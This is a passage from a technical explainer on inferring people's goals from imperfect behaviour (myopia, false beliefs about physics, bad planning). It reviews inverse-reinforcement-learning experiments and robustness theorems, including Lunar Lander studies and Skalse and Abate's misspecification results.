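A Boltzmann agent makes mistakes only in choosing an action. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, it would have to estimate the value of its actions perfectly to follow the formula exactly. The myopic agent instead misjudges those values, and does so in the same way every time it is in the same place.

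### Worse than not looking

The main experiment used 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Every action led to one of two states, with random probabilities. Three states each carried a reward with four possible values, giving 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched 3, 15 or 30 steps and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so none of its errors came from approximation.

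Chan and colleagues scored the observer by log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gives to the true reward function, averaged over many trials. An observer that is certain of the truth scores 0. One that considers all 64 reward functions equally likely and learns nothing scores ln 64, or 4.16. An observer that becomes confident of something false can do worse than that. In the earlier snack-and-meal example, the observer's log loss rises from 0.69 before it has seen anything to 12 after three snacks.

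When the observer knew the agent's bias, log loss varied somewhat from one bias to another. When the observer instead assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, log loss rose by far more than that variation, and could be higher than if the observer had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. The same assumption also made results much worse in the driving simulator.

Part of this is due to the choice of score and of β. The log-loss penalty for a confident error has no upper limit, and β = 10 makes an observer confident quickly. So the result shows only that a false model held with high confidence is worse than no model, not that Boltzmann models in general are worse than no model.

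An agent crosses a 5-by-5 gridworld of ice, where one move in five slips sideways. Falling into a hole carries a penalty of 10, and two cells hold rewards worth between 0 and 4. In one example, an agent with a horizon of four steps or fewer heads for a small reward near the bottom of the grid because the larger reward at the top is beyond its horizon. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann agent wrongly concludes that the bottom reward is not much smaller than the top one, because otherwise a Boltzmann agent would not head for it.

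Suppose the near reward is worth 1 and the far one 4, ignoring slips and discounting. At β = 10, the Boltzmann formula gives the near choice a probability of about one in ten trillion. If both rewards were worth 1, the probability would be one half. A single trip to the near reward therefore convinces the observer that the far reward is worth little more than the near one, or less. As long as the agent starts from the same place, the observer's forecast is right every time. But if the agent starts three steps from each reward, it goes straight to the larger one, which the observer has no reason to expect.

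### When a bias reveals more

In the same experiments, Chan and colleagues unexpectedly found that a biased agent can reveal *more* about its reward function than a rational one if the observer knows exactly what the bias is. With 30 steps of behaviour from the random environments, this happened for at least one strength of every bias except prospect bias. Strong optimism helped most, followed by the altered transition probabilities with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. (The setting n = 0.1 is the reverse of an illusion of control, since the agent treats a likely outcome as close to a coin toss.) These were the best of many settings, and others made inference harder, especially at the extremes.

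An observer can learn about a reward function only if different reward functions lead to different behaviour, and rational behaviour is often the same for many of them. In the gridworld, a rational agent takes a detour round a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward is worth 1 or 0. An agent with a horizon of five steps goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1 but not if it is worth 0, so an observer can infer the smaller reward's value from the agent's path.

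The driving task works the same way. A driver wants to merge into the right-hand lane, which has two slower cars in it, while staying close to a target speed. The driver plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first step, then plans again. The observer knows the planning horizon and has to infer which of four weights the driver puts on speed. An observer who learned nothing would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Chan and colleagues also tried a standard method that returns a single best estimate of the reward weights, and measured how closely the estimate's direction matched that of the true weights, with 1 for a perfect match.

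| Planning horizon | Log loss | Match between estimated and true weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.999 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.940 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.350 |

With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed, so the observer learned almost nothing about that weight. With a horizon of 3 or 5, the driver left the road to overtake the car in front if the weight on speed was high enough, and otherwise merged.

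The log losses fit this explanation closely. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking and two to merging, the observer narrows the possibilities to two, for a log loss of ln 2, or 0.693. If only one weight leads to overtaking, the observer identifies the weight a quarter of the time and is otherwise left with three possibilities, for an average log loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.824. So the weights probably split evenly at a horizon of 3 and one to three at a horizon of 5.

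Two details limit what the driving result shows. The simulation moves in steps of a tenth of a second, so even the driver with the longest horizon plans only 0.7 seconds ahead, and none of these drivers is rational in the ordinary sense. Chan and colleagues also gave the single-estimate method an advantage by starting its search at the true weights, which they did to stop it from getting stuck elsewhere.

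Ordinary noise can be informative too. Suppose one action is worth θ, which is positive, and the other is worth nothing. A rational agent always takes the valuable action, so its behaviour is the same for θ = 1 and θ = 3. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1 and 95% of the time if θ is 3, so an observer who knows β and watches for long enough can work out θ from how often the agent takes the worthless action. But an observer who assumed β = 2 would estimate θ at half its true value. Chan and colleagues accept that an observer needs a precise model of a bias to benefit from it.

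Knowing more about the reward also doesn't necessarily improve prediction. Of the three drivers, the one with a horizon of 7 has the reward that is hardest to infer, but its behaviour on this road is the easiest to predict, because it does the same thing whatever its weight on speed. The weight starts to matter when the situation changes. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments an agent must know the reward exactly to act well once the effects of its actions have changed, and that an observer can learn nothing about the reward from a rational demonstrator's behaviour in those environments.

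### The right bias in the wrong amount

No observer will have an exact model of a person, so it matters how well an approximate one works. When Chan and colleagues gave the observer the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, its log loss was in many cases still much lower than under the Boltzmann assumption. Even an observer that assumed the wrong kind of myopia (a low discount factor when the agent had a short horizon, or the reverse) did significantly better than one that assumed noise.

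The example of the snack and the meal suggests why. The observer that ignored discounting multiplied the odds on the wrong values by 55 with every snack. An observer that allows for discounting but keeps β at 1 multiplies them by 1.34 with the correct k of 1, and by 1.32 with k = 2. Doubling k makes hardly any difference because at either value the model can explain the snack without a preference for snacks over meals.

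Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that assuming a horizon shorter than the true one often gives better reward estimates when data are limited. A short horizon allows fewer distinct patterns of behaviour, so it is harder to overfit a small sample. They suggest learning the horizon together with the reward.

### Does tuning β repair the damage?

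Modelling each bias takes work, and it would be much simpler to keep the Boltzmann formula and lower β for agents who make more mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how far that goes. Their simulated agents crossed a 10-by-10 grid of coloured tiles, and the observer had to infer how much reward each colour gave. Ghosal and colleagues compared three observers:

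- a default observer, which assumed β = 1
- a fitted observer, which first watched the agent pursue four known reward functions and chose the β that best explained its behaviour
- an oracle, which had a perfect model of the bias.

They measured regret, the reward lost by planning for the inferred reward function instead of the true one. Regret is 0 when nothing is lost and 1 when the plan is no better than random actions. The agents had Boltzmann noise with β = 1 as well as their bias, so the default observer's model would have been exactly right for an unbiased agent.

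Fitting β helped considerably with myopia and extremal bias. For agents with both biases, regret was 0.37 for the default observer, 0.11 for the fitted one and 0.05 for the oracle, so fitting this one parameter closed about four fifths of the gap between the default observer and the oracle. Given standard errors of 0.08 and 0.10, the fitted observer may have been as good as the oracle here. In other settings, a large gap often remained.

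For the optimism bias, fitting β did not help, and regret grew as the agent became more optimistic or more pessimistic. Ghosal and colleagues found two reasons. The best β differed between reward functions, so a value fitted on known rewards did not carry over to an unknown one. At some strengths of the bias, no value of β matched the behaviour well.

Myopia had neither problem, but fitting could still fail. When the agent discounted very steeply (γ = 0.1), the best β was almost the same for every reward function and the formula fit the behaviour almost perfectly. The fitted observer still did worse than the oracle because the wrong reward functions fit about equally well, so a close fit was no evidence that the observer had found the right reward.

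Fitting β helps mainly by making the observer more cautious. Ghosal and colleagues prove that once an agent makes a mistake, the likelihood of its true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Assuming too low a β does less harm. If the agent never makes mistakes, its true reward function is among the best explanations at any β, and a low β only leaves the observer less certain than it could be. In their simulations of myopic agents, lowering the default observer's β from 1 to 0.5 brought it closer to the other two observers, and raising it to 5 left it further behind.

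In the snack example, a lower β only slows the observer's move towards the wrong values. If the observer calibrated β on this agent while knowing its true values, it would see the agent take the worse option every time, and the best fit would be β = 0. With that β, the observer would never update from its prior. That is better than becoming nearly certain of something false, but it discards everything that an observer who knew about the discounting could have learned from the choices.

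A single β failed more completely in an experiment on language models. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's choices between pairs of answers and then trains a language model to score highly on it. They simulated choosers who preferred an answer reflecting a cognitive bias, such as anchoring, to the correct answer three times out of four. The model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time before training, and about 1.7% of the time after training with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

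The Boltzmann formula explains why the value of β made no difference. To match choices that favour the biased answer three to one, the fitted reward for that answer must exceed the other's by (ln 3)/β. This gap is 1.1 at β = 1 and 11 at β = 0.1, and it is positive at every β. Training then pushes the model towards the answer with the higher reward.

Horter and colleagues got 67.6% of answers correct by setting β separately for each comparison, with a low value whenever another language model classified the chosen answer as probably reflecting a bias. This works because it gives biased choices less weight than the others, which a uniform β cannot do. It also depends on detecting the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over the fixed-β baseline for the 21 kinds of bias that the second model detected most reliably, but by at most 1 point for the four kinds on which its detection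 was near chance. Adjusting β can therefore correct for a bias if something else already indicates where the bias is, but an observer with that information effectively has a model of the bias already.

### Simulated biases and real people

Chan and colleagues use simulated agents for two reasons. People have a mixture of biases, some of them still undiscovered, and an experimenter cannot assign them one at a time. An experimenter also cannot look up a person's true reward function. Asking people about it doesn't solve the problem, because their biases may affect what they say as well as what they do.

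Because the agents are simulated, the experiments can show how much a given bias *would* matter but not which biases people have or how strong they are. Each agent has the same bias at the same strength everywhere, and the best observer uses the equation that generated the behaviour. Observers of real people have to identify the bias themselves, and Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that some distortions in how an agent perceives its rewards produce exactly the same actions as undistorted perception in a different environment.

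Ghosal and colleagues assigned seven people a known reward function by telling them how much each colour of tile was worth, then had them steer across the grid at six moves per second. Fitting β gave lower regret than using the default value for these demonstrations (p = 0.02). When the same people compared two finished routes with no time limit, they were close to optimal and fitting made no clear difference (p = 0.34). This supports using a different β for different kinds of evidence. But the study is small, and the errors people make under time pressure with an assigned goal may be closer to random slips than the errors they make in pursuing their own goals.

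Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, modelled people who had not been assigned a table of rewards. In simulated tasks, 52 people crossed a road and 47 overtook cars on a highway. The standard method, which assumes unlimited foresight, predicted the next action correctly 54.9% of the time in the crossing task and 62.9% in the highway task. A model with a single limited planning depth reached 61.0% and 65.4%, and one whose depth could also vary with the situation reached 64.7% and 71.8%. This suggests that real drivers, unlike those in the merging task, do not have one fixed horizon.

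Accounting for limited foresight improved the forecasts, but the inferred rewards stayed similar. The rewards inferred with and without it had a correlation of about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 in the highway task, almost as high as between repeated runs of the same method. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, by contrast, ignoring myopia made the inferred reward badly wrong. Limited foresight may matter less on these roads, or both methods may be wrong in the same way. Kim and colleagues cannot tell which, because they have no true reward to compare against.

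A neural network trained to copy people's actions, with no model of goals or planning, predicted them better than either method, scoring 68.9% and 79.4% on the two tasks. The test used new episodes of the same tasks, where copying works best. An inferred reward should have the advantage when the task changes, but no one has yet made that comparison with real people.

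## A pilot who misjudges gravity: agents with false beliefs about how the world works

The short-sighted driver knew how the car would respond to the wheel. Someone can also plan well but with a wrong idea of what their actions will do. In the computer game Lunar Lander, the player uses a main engine and two side thrusters to steer a falling spacecraft onto a landing pad. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, recorded ten people playing it. The players generally failed to allow for gravity, and they tended to hit the ground before reaching a pad that was off to one side.

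A pilot who misjudges gravity has a faulty world model, the internal picture of how the environment works that the pilot uses to plan. The mistake distorts every flight because it concerns how actions produce their effects, whereas a diner who wrongly thinks a shop is open is mistaken about one fact and finds out on arrival.

### Where was the pilot trying to land?

Suppose a pad is 100 metres to the right of the starting point. The pilot picks a sideways speed at the start and keeps to it. The fall takes 8 seconds, but the pilot underestimates gravity and expects it to take 10. The pilot therefore picks a speed of 10 metres per second and crashes after travelling only 80 metres sideways.

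An observer who assumes the pilot has full knowledge works out that a pilot aiming for 100 metres would have chosen 12.5 metres per second. A speed of 10 makes sense only for someone aiming for 80 metres, so the observer infers that the pilot wanted to land where they crashed. Using that goal, the observer can perfectly predict further flights from the same place, but not flights that start nearer the pad.

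| Starting point | Where the pilot comes down | Observer's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 80 m | 80 m |
| 50 m | 90 m | 80 m |
| 90 m | 98 m | 80 m |

From 90 metres, the observer even gets the direction wrong, expecting the pilot to fly left.

Even an observer who allows for false beliefs can't tell from the speed of one flight both where the pilot wants to land and how long the pilot expects to fall. A speed of 10 metres per second fits a target of 100 metres and an expected fall of 10 seconds, but it also fits a target of 160 metres and an expected fall of 16 seconds. A second flight from a different starting point would distinguish between them. If the same pilot chooses 5 metres per second when starting from the 50-metre mark, only a target of 100 metres and an expected fall of 10 seconds fit both flights. Alternatively, the observer could tell the pilot where to land, and a single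 flight would then show how long the pilot expects to fall.

### Inferring the pilot's physics

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) watched people attempt tasks with known goals and inferred the physics under which their actions would have been nearly optimal. They could then use that physics to work out what the same people wanted in tasks with unknown goals.

Their behaviour model is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, with Q-values defined by two equations:

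Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, R is the reward, and γ is the discount factor. The sum in Q is over next states, and the sum in V is over actions. V is a smoothed maximum, the value of a state to someone who will keep choosing noisily. Inverse reinforcement learning normally takes T from the real world and solves for R, but Reddy and colleagues took R as known and solved for the T that the player believes in.

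Fitting T to recordings of the spacecraft's motion would not work, because they show where the craft went, not where the player expected it to go. The player's expectations show up only in their choice of buttons. The method therefore adjusts T and the Q-values together to make the recorded button presses probable, with a penalty wherever the Q-values do not satisfy the first equation.

With only one task, this search can find a useless answer. If T predicts that every button leads straight to the target, then any button press looks sensible. Reddy and colleagues addressed this first by using many tasks with different targets but the same T, so that a single T has to explain the button presses in all of them. They also tried assuming that players mix up the real effects of the controls but do not imagine impossible ones. In simulations, this assumption helped when the player was confused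 in the same way everywhere, but its effect varied when the confusion differed from place to place.

One simulated player steered a point with the arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the player believed that they controlled speed and that inertia did not exist, so it swung back and forth around the target or flew out of bounds. The idea came from a classic study in which people's judgments about moving objects were closer to Aristotle's physics than to Newton's. The method correctly inferred that the player believed speed does not carry over from one moment to the next.

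Another simulation tested goal inference directly. The player moved around a 7-by-7 grid using scrambled direction buttons. A standard algorithm that assumed the player knew what the buttons did failed to learn the reward function, but the same algorithm learned it accurately when Reddy and colleagues gave it the player's inferred beliefs. An algorithm that estimated the rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than one that first learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards.

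### Twelve players and a slower game

Reddy and colleagues then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine possible pad positions. After 9 to 18 practice games, each person played 45 games with computer assistance and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. To infer the players' beliefs, the researchers compared 100 random settings of seven physical parameters, including engine power and game speed. Game speed mattered far more than the others, and the players' actions made the most sense in a game slower than the real one. Slowing the game weakens its forces, which fits the researchers' impression that people flew as though gravity were weaker than it was.

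Reddy and colleagues could not observe players' true beliefs directly, so they tested the inferred physics by using it to help players. When a player pressed a button, the program computed where the player expected the craft to go, then chose the action whose real effect was closest to that expectation. The program did not need to know where the pad was. For each new player, it used beliefs inferred from earlier players' unassisted games.

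With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for each). The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players increased their actions from 18 to 84 a minute, which let them steady the craft by switching quickly between thrusters. They also rated the two versions of the game on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Without help | With help |
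|---|---|---|
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My *intended* actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last row is the most telling because players felt that the game did what they intended much more when the program was overriding them. When they played without help, the game obeyed every button press exactly. The program must therefore have been right fairly often about what they were trying to do.

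It is less clear that the players had false beliefs about gravity. A player who understood the physics but reacted slowly might also fly in a way that suits a slower game. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people know the true physics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. These explanations lead to different forecasts, since a lesson on gravity would help a misinformed player but not a slow one. The study also compared assisted play only with unassisted play, so some of the benefit may have come from slowing the craft down, which could help any player.

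The method also assumes that the player's beliefs stay the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that most work on inferring rewards from imperfect behaviour makes this assumption. Reddy and colleagues had in mind people who still find a system unintuitive after practising with it, and their players did not feel they were improving much without help (3.08 out of 7). If a pilot were still learning, the inferred physics would go out of date, and the observer would predict crashes that no longer happen.

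### How accurate does the model have to be?

An inferred world model will never be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly right one leads to a nearly right goal. Hong and colleagues proved two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. In both, the reward error is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters. In their version of Lunar Lander, the only reward parameter is the position of the landing pad. The model error is the KL divergence between the agent's actual action probabilities and those given by the observer's model.

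The discouraging result, their Theorem 2, applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as setting a throttle anywhere between 0 and 1. For any dataset, any behaviour model and any limit on the model error, however small, there is an agent that stays within the limit in every state and for every reward function. Its most likely actions are exactly those in the dataset, but the observer gets its reward badly wrong.

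Suppose the observer sees a single action, full throttle, and infers that the agent values high settings. The agent actually values low settings, but it greatly overrates a very narrow range of settings ending at full throttle. The range is so narrow that the agent hardly ever chooses a setting inside it, which keeps the KL divergence tiny. But the agent's probability density is very high within that range, and the observed action falls there.

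Hong and colleagues state that the squared error can exceed half the largest squared distance between any two parameter values. This is slightly too strong, because an estimate in the middle of a range is never further than half the range from the truth, so the general figure is a quarter. That is still a very large error from an arbitrarily small fault in the model.

As Hong and colleagues say, such an agent is unlikely to exist. It would have to be biased at exactly the actions the observer happened to record and unbiased at nearly identical ones. A new set of observations of the same agent would almost certainly include none of the biased actions.

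### When a small model error is safe

The encouraging result, their Theorem 3, rules out agents like this one by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that, for every action in every state, the logarithm of the action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least some positive number c. As a reward increases, an action's probability can then rise and later fall, but it can't fall and later rise. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never switch them to vanilla.

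If the agent and the observer's model both satisfy this assumption, then

E[‖θ̂ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[D(π*‖π̂)]

Here θ* and θ̂ denote the true and inferred reward parameters, π* is the agent's actual behaviour, and π̂ is the observer's model of it. The left side averages over possible datasets. The right side averages over the states the agent visits, with the reward parameters set to their true values.

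An observer with plenty of data picks the parameters that make its model fit the behaviour best. A perfect description of the behaviour would fit better than the observer's model with the true parameters by exactly the KL divergence, so the chosen parameters can fit better than the true ones by at most that amount. Because of log-concavity, the fit gets worse by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the chosen parameters. The true parameters fit almost as well as the chosen ones, so the two must be close.

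This result is more reassuring when c is larger. In the earlier choice between an action worth θ and an action worth nothing, with β = 1, c is about 0.2 if θ lies between 0 and 1. A KL divergence of 0.01 then limits the expected squared error to 0.1. If θ can be as high as 4, c falls to about 0.018 and the limit rises to 1.1, because an agent that almost always takes the better action reveals little about how much better it is.

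The assumption can also fail for an ordinary noisy agent with no bias. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which going up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As θ increases, the agent chooses this move less often, then more often again.

Hong and colleagues also worked out how far a false belief can move an agent's behaviour. Let |A| be the number of available actions and Rₘₐₓ the largest possible reward. If the agent's transition probabilities differ from the observer's by at most Δ in total for any action, then

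KL divergence ≤ 2|A|Rₘₐₓ Δ / (1 − γ)²

For a myopic agent with discount factor γ*, watched by an observer who assumes γ̂,

KL divergence ≤ 2|A|Rₘₐₓ |γ̂ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ*))

Both limits shrink to zero as the observer's assumption approaches the truth, but they can be far too loose to estimate the actual error. With 5 actions, a largest reward of 3 and γ = 0.98, moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another gives a limit of 1,500. Even the worse hypothesis in the snack-and-meal example had a divergence of only about 4. The experiments are therefore a better guide than these formulas to how large the errors are in practice.

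### Tests on grids and in the lander

The grids had a goal worth 3 and a nearer waypoint worth 1, with lava to avoid on the way. Each move had a 30% chance of going in a direction the agent hadn't chosen. Hong and colleagues gave some agents an illusion of control, so they underestimated this chance and headed for the distant goal too readily. Others were myopic and settled for the waypoint. The observer had to infer the value of the goal, assuming that the agents were noisily rational and used the correct probabilities and discount factor.

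In all three grid layouts, small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the error grew less than proportionally with the difference in behaviour. The same misjudgment of the slips caused different amounts of reward error in different layouts, and the error was largest where the misjudgment changed the agent's behaviour most. To judge whether a false belief matters, an observer therefore needs to consider how much it changes what the agent does, as well as how false it is.

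Hong and colleagues got similar results with simulated lander pilots that misjudged the power of the side thrusters and with pilots whose training they stopped early.

For the test with people, the researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled flights of their ten players. An observer then inferred the pad's position from the network's flights, using a model that mixed a near-optimal pilot with the imitation of the players. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the imitation's share of the mixture rose, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

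This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The observer's model improved in a straight line towards the network that produced the behaviour. A psychologist who corrects one bias at a time might take a less direct route, and could make the inference worse along the way by removing one of two errors that had been cancelling out. The observer also had to infer only one number, the pad's location. It already knew that the pilot wanted to land on a pad, which ruled out most of the ways to misread a goal.

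The results are consistent with the damage Chan and colleagues measured in their biased agents. Theorem 3 guarantees a small reward error only when the model error is small, and treating a strongly myopic agent as merely noisy is a large model error.

### When a tiny error is not safe

Skalse and Abate reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which studies three standard behaviour models: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and maximum causal entropy, the kind of noisy planning Reddy and colleagues assumed. A model is robust to an error here if, despite the error, it is guaranteed to find a reward function with exactly the same optimal behaviour as the true one. Skalse and Abate proved that none of the three is robust to a wrong transition function (the full set of transition probabilities) or a wrong discount factor.

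That is a strict standard, and Skalse and Abate presumed at the time that a nearly correct discount factor would give nearly correct results. They later showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that it need not. They measured error by how differently two reward functions rank all possible ways of behaving, on a scale from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite ranking. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the discount factor or the transition function is wrong by any amount, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible.

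The proof relies on rewards and penalties that cancel out. Suppose a pilot can fly straight to base for a reward of 5, or stop at a fuel depot on the way for no reward. Now add a reward of 900 for reaching the depot and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If the pilot's discount factor is 0.90, the two additions are together worth 900 − 0.90 × 1,000 = 0, so the pilot behaves as before. The pilot's behaviour also stays the same with a penalty of 900 followed by a reward of 1,000.

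Suppose the observer believes the discount factor is 0.89. The bonus followed by the charge would then be worth 900 − 890 = 10, so stopping would be better than flying straight to base. With the charge first, stopping would be worth −10, so it would be worse. Pilots with these two reward functions behave identically, so the observer reaches the same conclusion about both, even though its assumed discount factor implies that they have opposite preferences. It must therefore be badly wrong about at least one of them. Bringing the assumed discount factor closer to the truth doesn't help, because payments ten times as large have the same effect at 0.899.

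False beliefs about the physics work the same way. An action that leads to +500 or −500 with equal probability has an expected value of 0, but the expected value rises to 10 if the chance of the better outcome is 51%. A pilot who believes the odds are even ignores these outcomes, while an observer who assumes 51% expects them to affect the pilot's choice.

Some other errors are harmless. A wrong β does not affect the inferred ranking if the agent follows the Boltzmann formula, because it only rescales the rewards. Skalse and Abate also proved that a Boltzmann observer finds a reward function with the right optimal behaviour whenever the agent takes the best actions most often and takes every action sometimes, whatever the pattern of its other mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference*, a 2025 paper on learning behaviour models from data, leaves out these exceptions when it describes a wrong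 behaviour model as almost always producing an incorrect reward function. The exceptions don't cover the pilot, though, because misjudging gravity leads the pilot to choose the wrong speed most of the time.

### Why both results can be true

Hong and colleagues' guarantee and Skalse and Abate's proof that no guarantee exists are both correct, because they are about different things.

| | Hong and colleagues | Skalse and Abate |
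|---|---|---|
| Reward error | Squared distance between parameters | Difference in how the rewards rank ways of behaving |
| Model error | Difference in the agent's actions | Difference in the discount factor or transition function |
| Possible rewards | A family in which one member fits best | Any reward for any move between states |
| Standard | Average over datasets | Worst case over reward functions |

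The third row matters most. With payments at the fuel depot, several reward functions fit the pilot's behaviour equally well. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits best, and strong log-concavity requires the fit to get worse in every direction away from it. If the observer has to infer only the position of the pad, the reward functions it considers cannot include the cancelling payments.

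Skalse and Abate object that the assumption of a unique best fit is false in most real problems, and that nobody has established when log-concavity holds. They also criticise squared distance, because doubling every reward changes the distance a great deal without affecting any preference. Two tiny reward functions with opposite signs, meanwhile, are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues accept that better measures exist, and they set aside whether the reward is identifiable to study model error alone.

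Skalse and Abate acknowledge, however, that theirs is a worst-case analysis, in which one problematic pair of reward functions is enough to invalidate a guarantee. Few pilots have a reason to value arriving at a depot at 900 and leaving it at −1,000. Ruling out such rewards in advance could restore some guarantees. For example, if only one move in the environment carries a reward, a wrong discount factor does no harm to the inferred optimal behaviour. But the observer then has to be sure that the true reward function has not been ruled out as well.

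So the better guide depends on how much the observer already knows. A roughly correct picture of the pilot's beliefs is probably enough to find out which of nine pads the pilot is aiming for. But learning everything the pilot cares about from behaviour alone requires further assumptions about what people value, even if that picture is very accurate.

### Forecasts in a new environment

Neither kind of guarantee covers predicting an agent in new conditions, which is what inverse planning is most useful for. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this. They measure the error in the reward itself because some environments amplify small differences between the true and inferred rewards, so one cannot limit the eventual loss without knowing something about the new environment.

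For example, suppose landing is worth 5 to a pilot and hovering is worth nothing, but an observer infers that each step of hovering is worth 0.01. The squared error is only 0.0001. If the craft has fuel for 20 steps, the observer values hovering at no more than 0.2 and correctly predicts that the pilot will land. If the craft has unlimited fuel and the discount factor is 0.999, the observer values hovering forever at 0.01/(1 − 0.999) = 10 and wrongly predicts that the pilot will never land.

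The problem remains even when the behaviour model is correct, as the gym example showed for a change in discounting. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that an observer using the standard models also cannot be sure of learning a reward function that still works when the transition function changes. Watching the agent in several environments can help. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that the learned reward will carry over if the environments differ enough in how actions work, even if the observer never fully identifies it.

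Two papers from 2026 give guarantees for particular kinds of error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a demonstrator whose behaviour can be explained by a reward close to the true one, such as a person who is slightly mistaken about the objective. The learned reward then transfers about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour would, apart from the usual estimation error. The pilot fits this description only if the misjudgment is slight. The pilot seems to be aiming for 80 metres when flying from 0, 90 metres when flying from 50, and 98 metres when flying from 90, so no single target explains all three flights.

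In *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), the learner's own model of the world is wrong. The learner uses people's choices between pairs of outcomes, and the faults in its model add a term to the reward error, separate from the error due to limited data.

To predict what the pilot will do in new conditions, an observer also needs to know what the pilot will believe in them. Suppose the craft now starts four times as high, so that the fall takes 16 seconds instead of 8, with the pad still 100 metres away. A pilot who underestimates gravity expects the fall to take 20 seconds, flies at 5 metres per second and again crashes at 80 metres. A pilot who thinks that every fall takes 10 seconds flies at 10 metres per second and comes down at 160 metres. Both pilots would have flown identically from the original height, so the observer could not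 have told them apart by watching more of those flights. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies the same difficulty in AI systems whose world models are unknown.

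## A puzzle solver who plans badly: mistakes that are not random noise

The pilot had a false picture of how the craft would move. Someone with an accurate picture can still fail by not thinking far enough ahead, like a person who lets the front door lock behind them and then remembers their keys are inside. Boltzmann rationality treats each mistake as independent of the last, but a single bad plan produces a whole series of bad actions.

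### One mistake, six bad actions

In a maze where each key opens one door and then disappears, an agent holding one key stands in a corridor. A door is five steps to its left, and behind it are a second door and then a blue gem. Another door, to its right, leads to a room with two more keys. A yellow gem lies in the open, further left. An agent that wants the blue gem should go right, collect both keys and come back. This one walks left, opens the first door with its only key and gets stuck at the second.

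Suppose the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 and a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can step left or right at each point. If the agent wants the blue gem, each step left wastes two steps, because the agent has to step back. If it wants the yellow gem, each step right also wastes two. Each step left therefore multiplies the odds that the agent wants yellow rather than blue by e², or about 7.4.

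Next, the agent opens the door. If the gem is worth 50 and the best remaining route to it takes 30 steps, opening this door loses a net value of 20. For an agent that wants the yellow gem, it wastes only one step. The observer therefore assigns yellow an even higher probability. A person watching would conclude the opposite, because an agent that wants the yellow gem has no reason to open that door.

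Another observer allows for bad plans. It assumes that 10% of agents who want the blue gem would simply head for the nearest door, and that an agent who wants the yellow gem would open a door by accident 1% of the time. One bad plan explains all six actions, so the observer counts the plan's 10% probability only once.

| Actions so far | Odds for the Boltzmann observer | Odds for the observer who allows for bad plans |
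|---|---|---|
| None | Even | Even |
| Five steps left | 22,026 to 1 on yellow | 10 to 1 on yellow |
| Opens the left-hand door | About 3 trillion to 1 on yellow | 10 to 1 on blue |

The Boltzmann observer predicts that the agent will turn round and fetch the yellow gem, while the other observer predicts that it will go through the door and stop at the next door. As in the snack and meal example, a lower β would only make the Boltzmann observer move more slowly towards the wrong answer.

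### Inferring the plan along with the goal

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modelled the agent as a planner with limited patience. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a search budget at random. This is the number of states the agent will examine before it stops thinking, and it averaged 38 in their main experiments.
2. Search for a route, using a noisy version of a standard algorithm called A*. The algorithm scores each state by f, the cost of getting there plus a rough estimate of the distance still to go. The agent examines a state next with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where a larger γ makes the search more random.
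3. When the budget runs out, adopt the route to the last state examined, even if it stops short of the goal.
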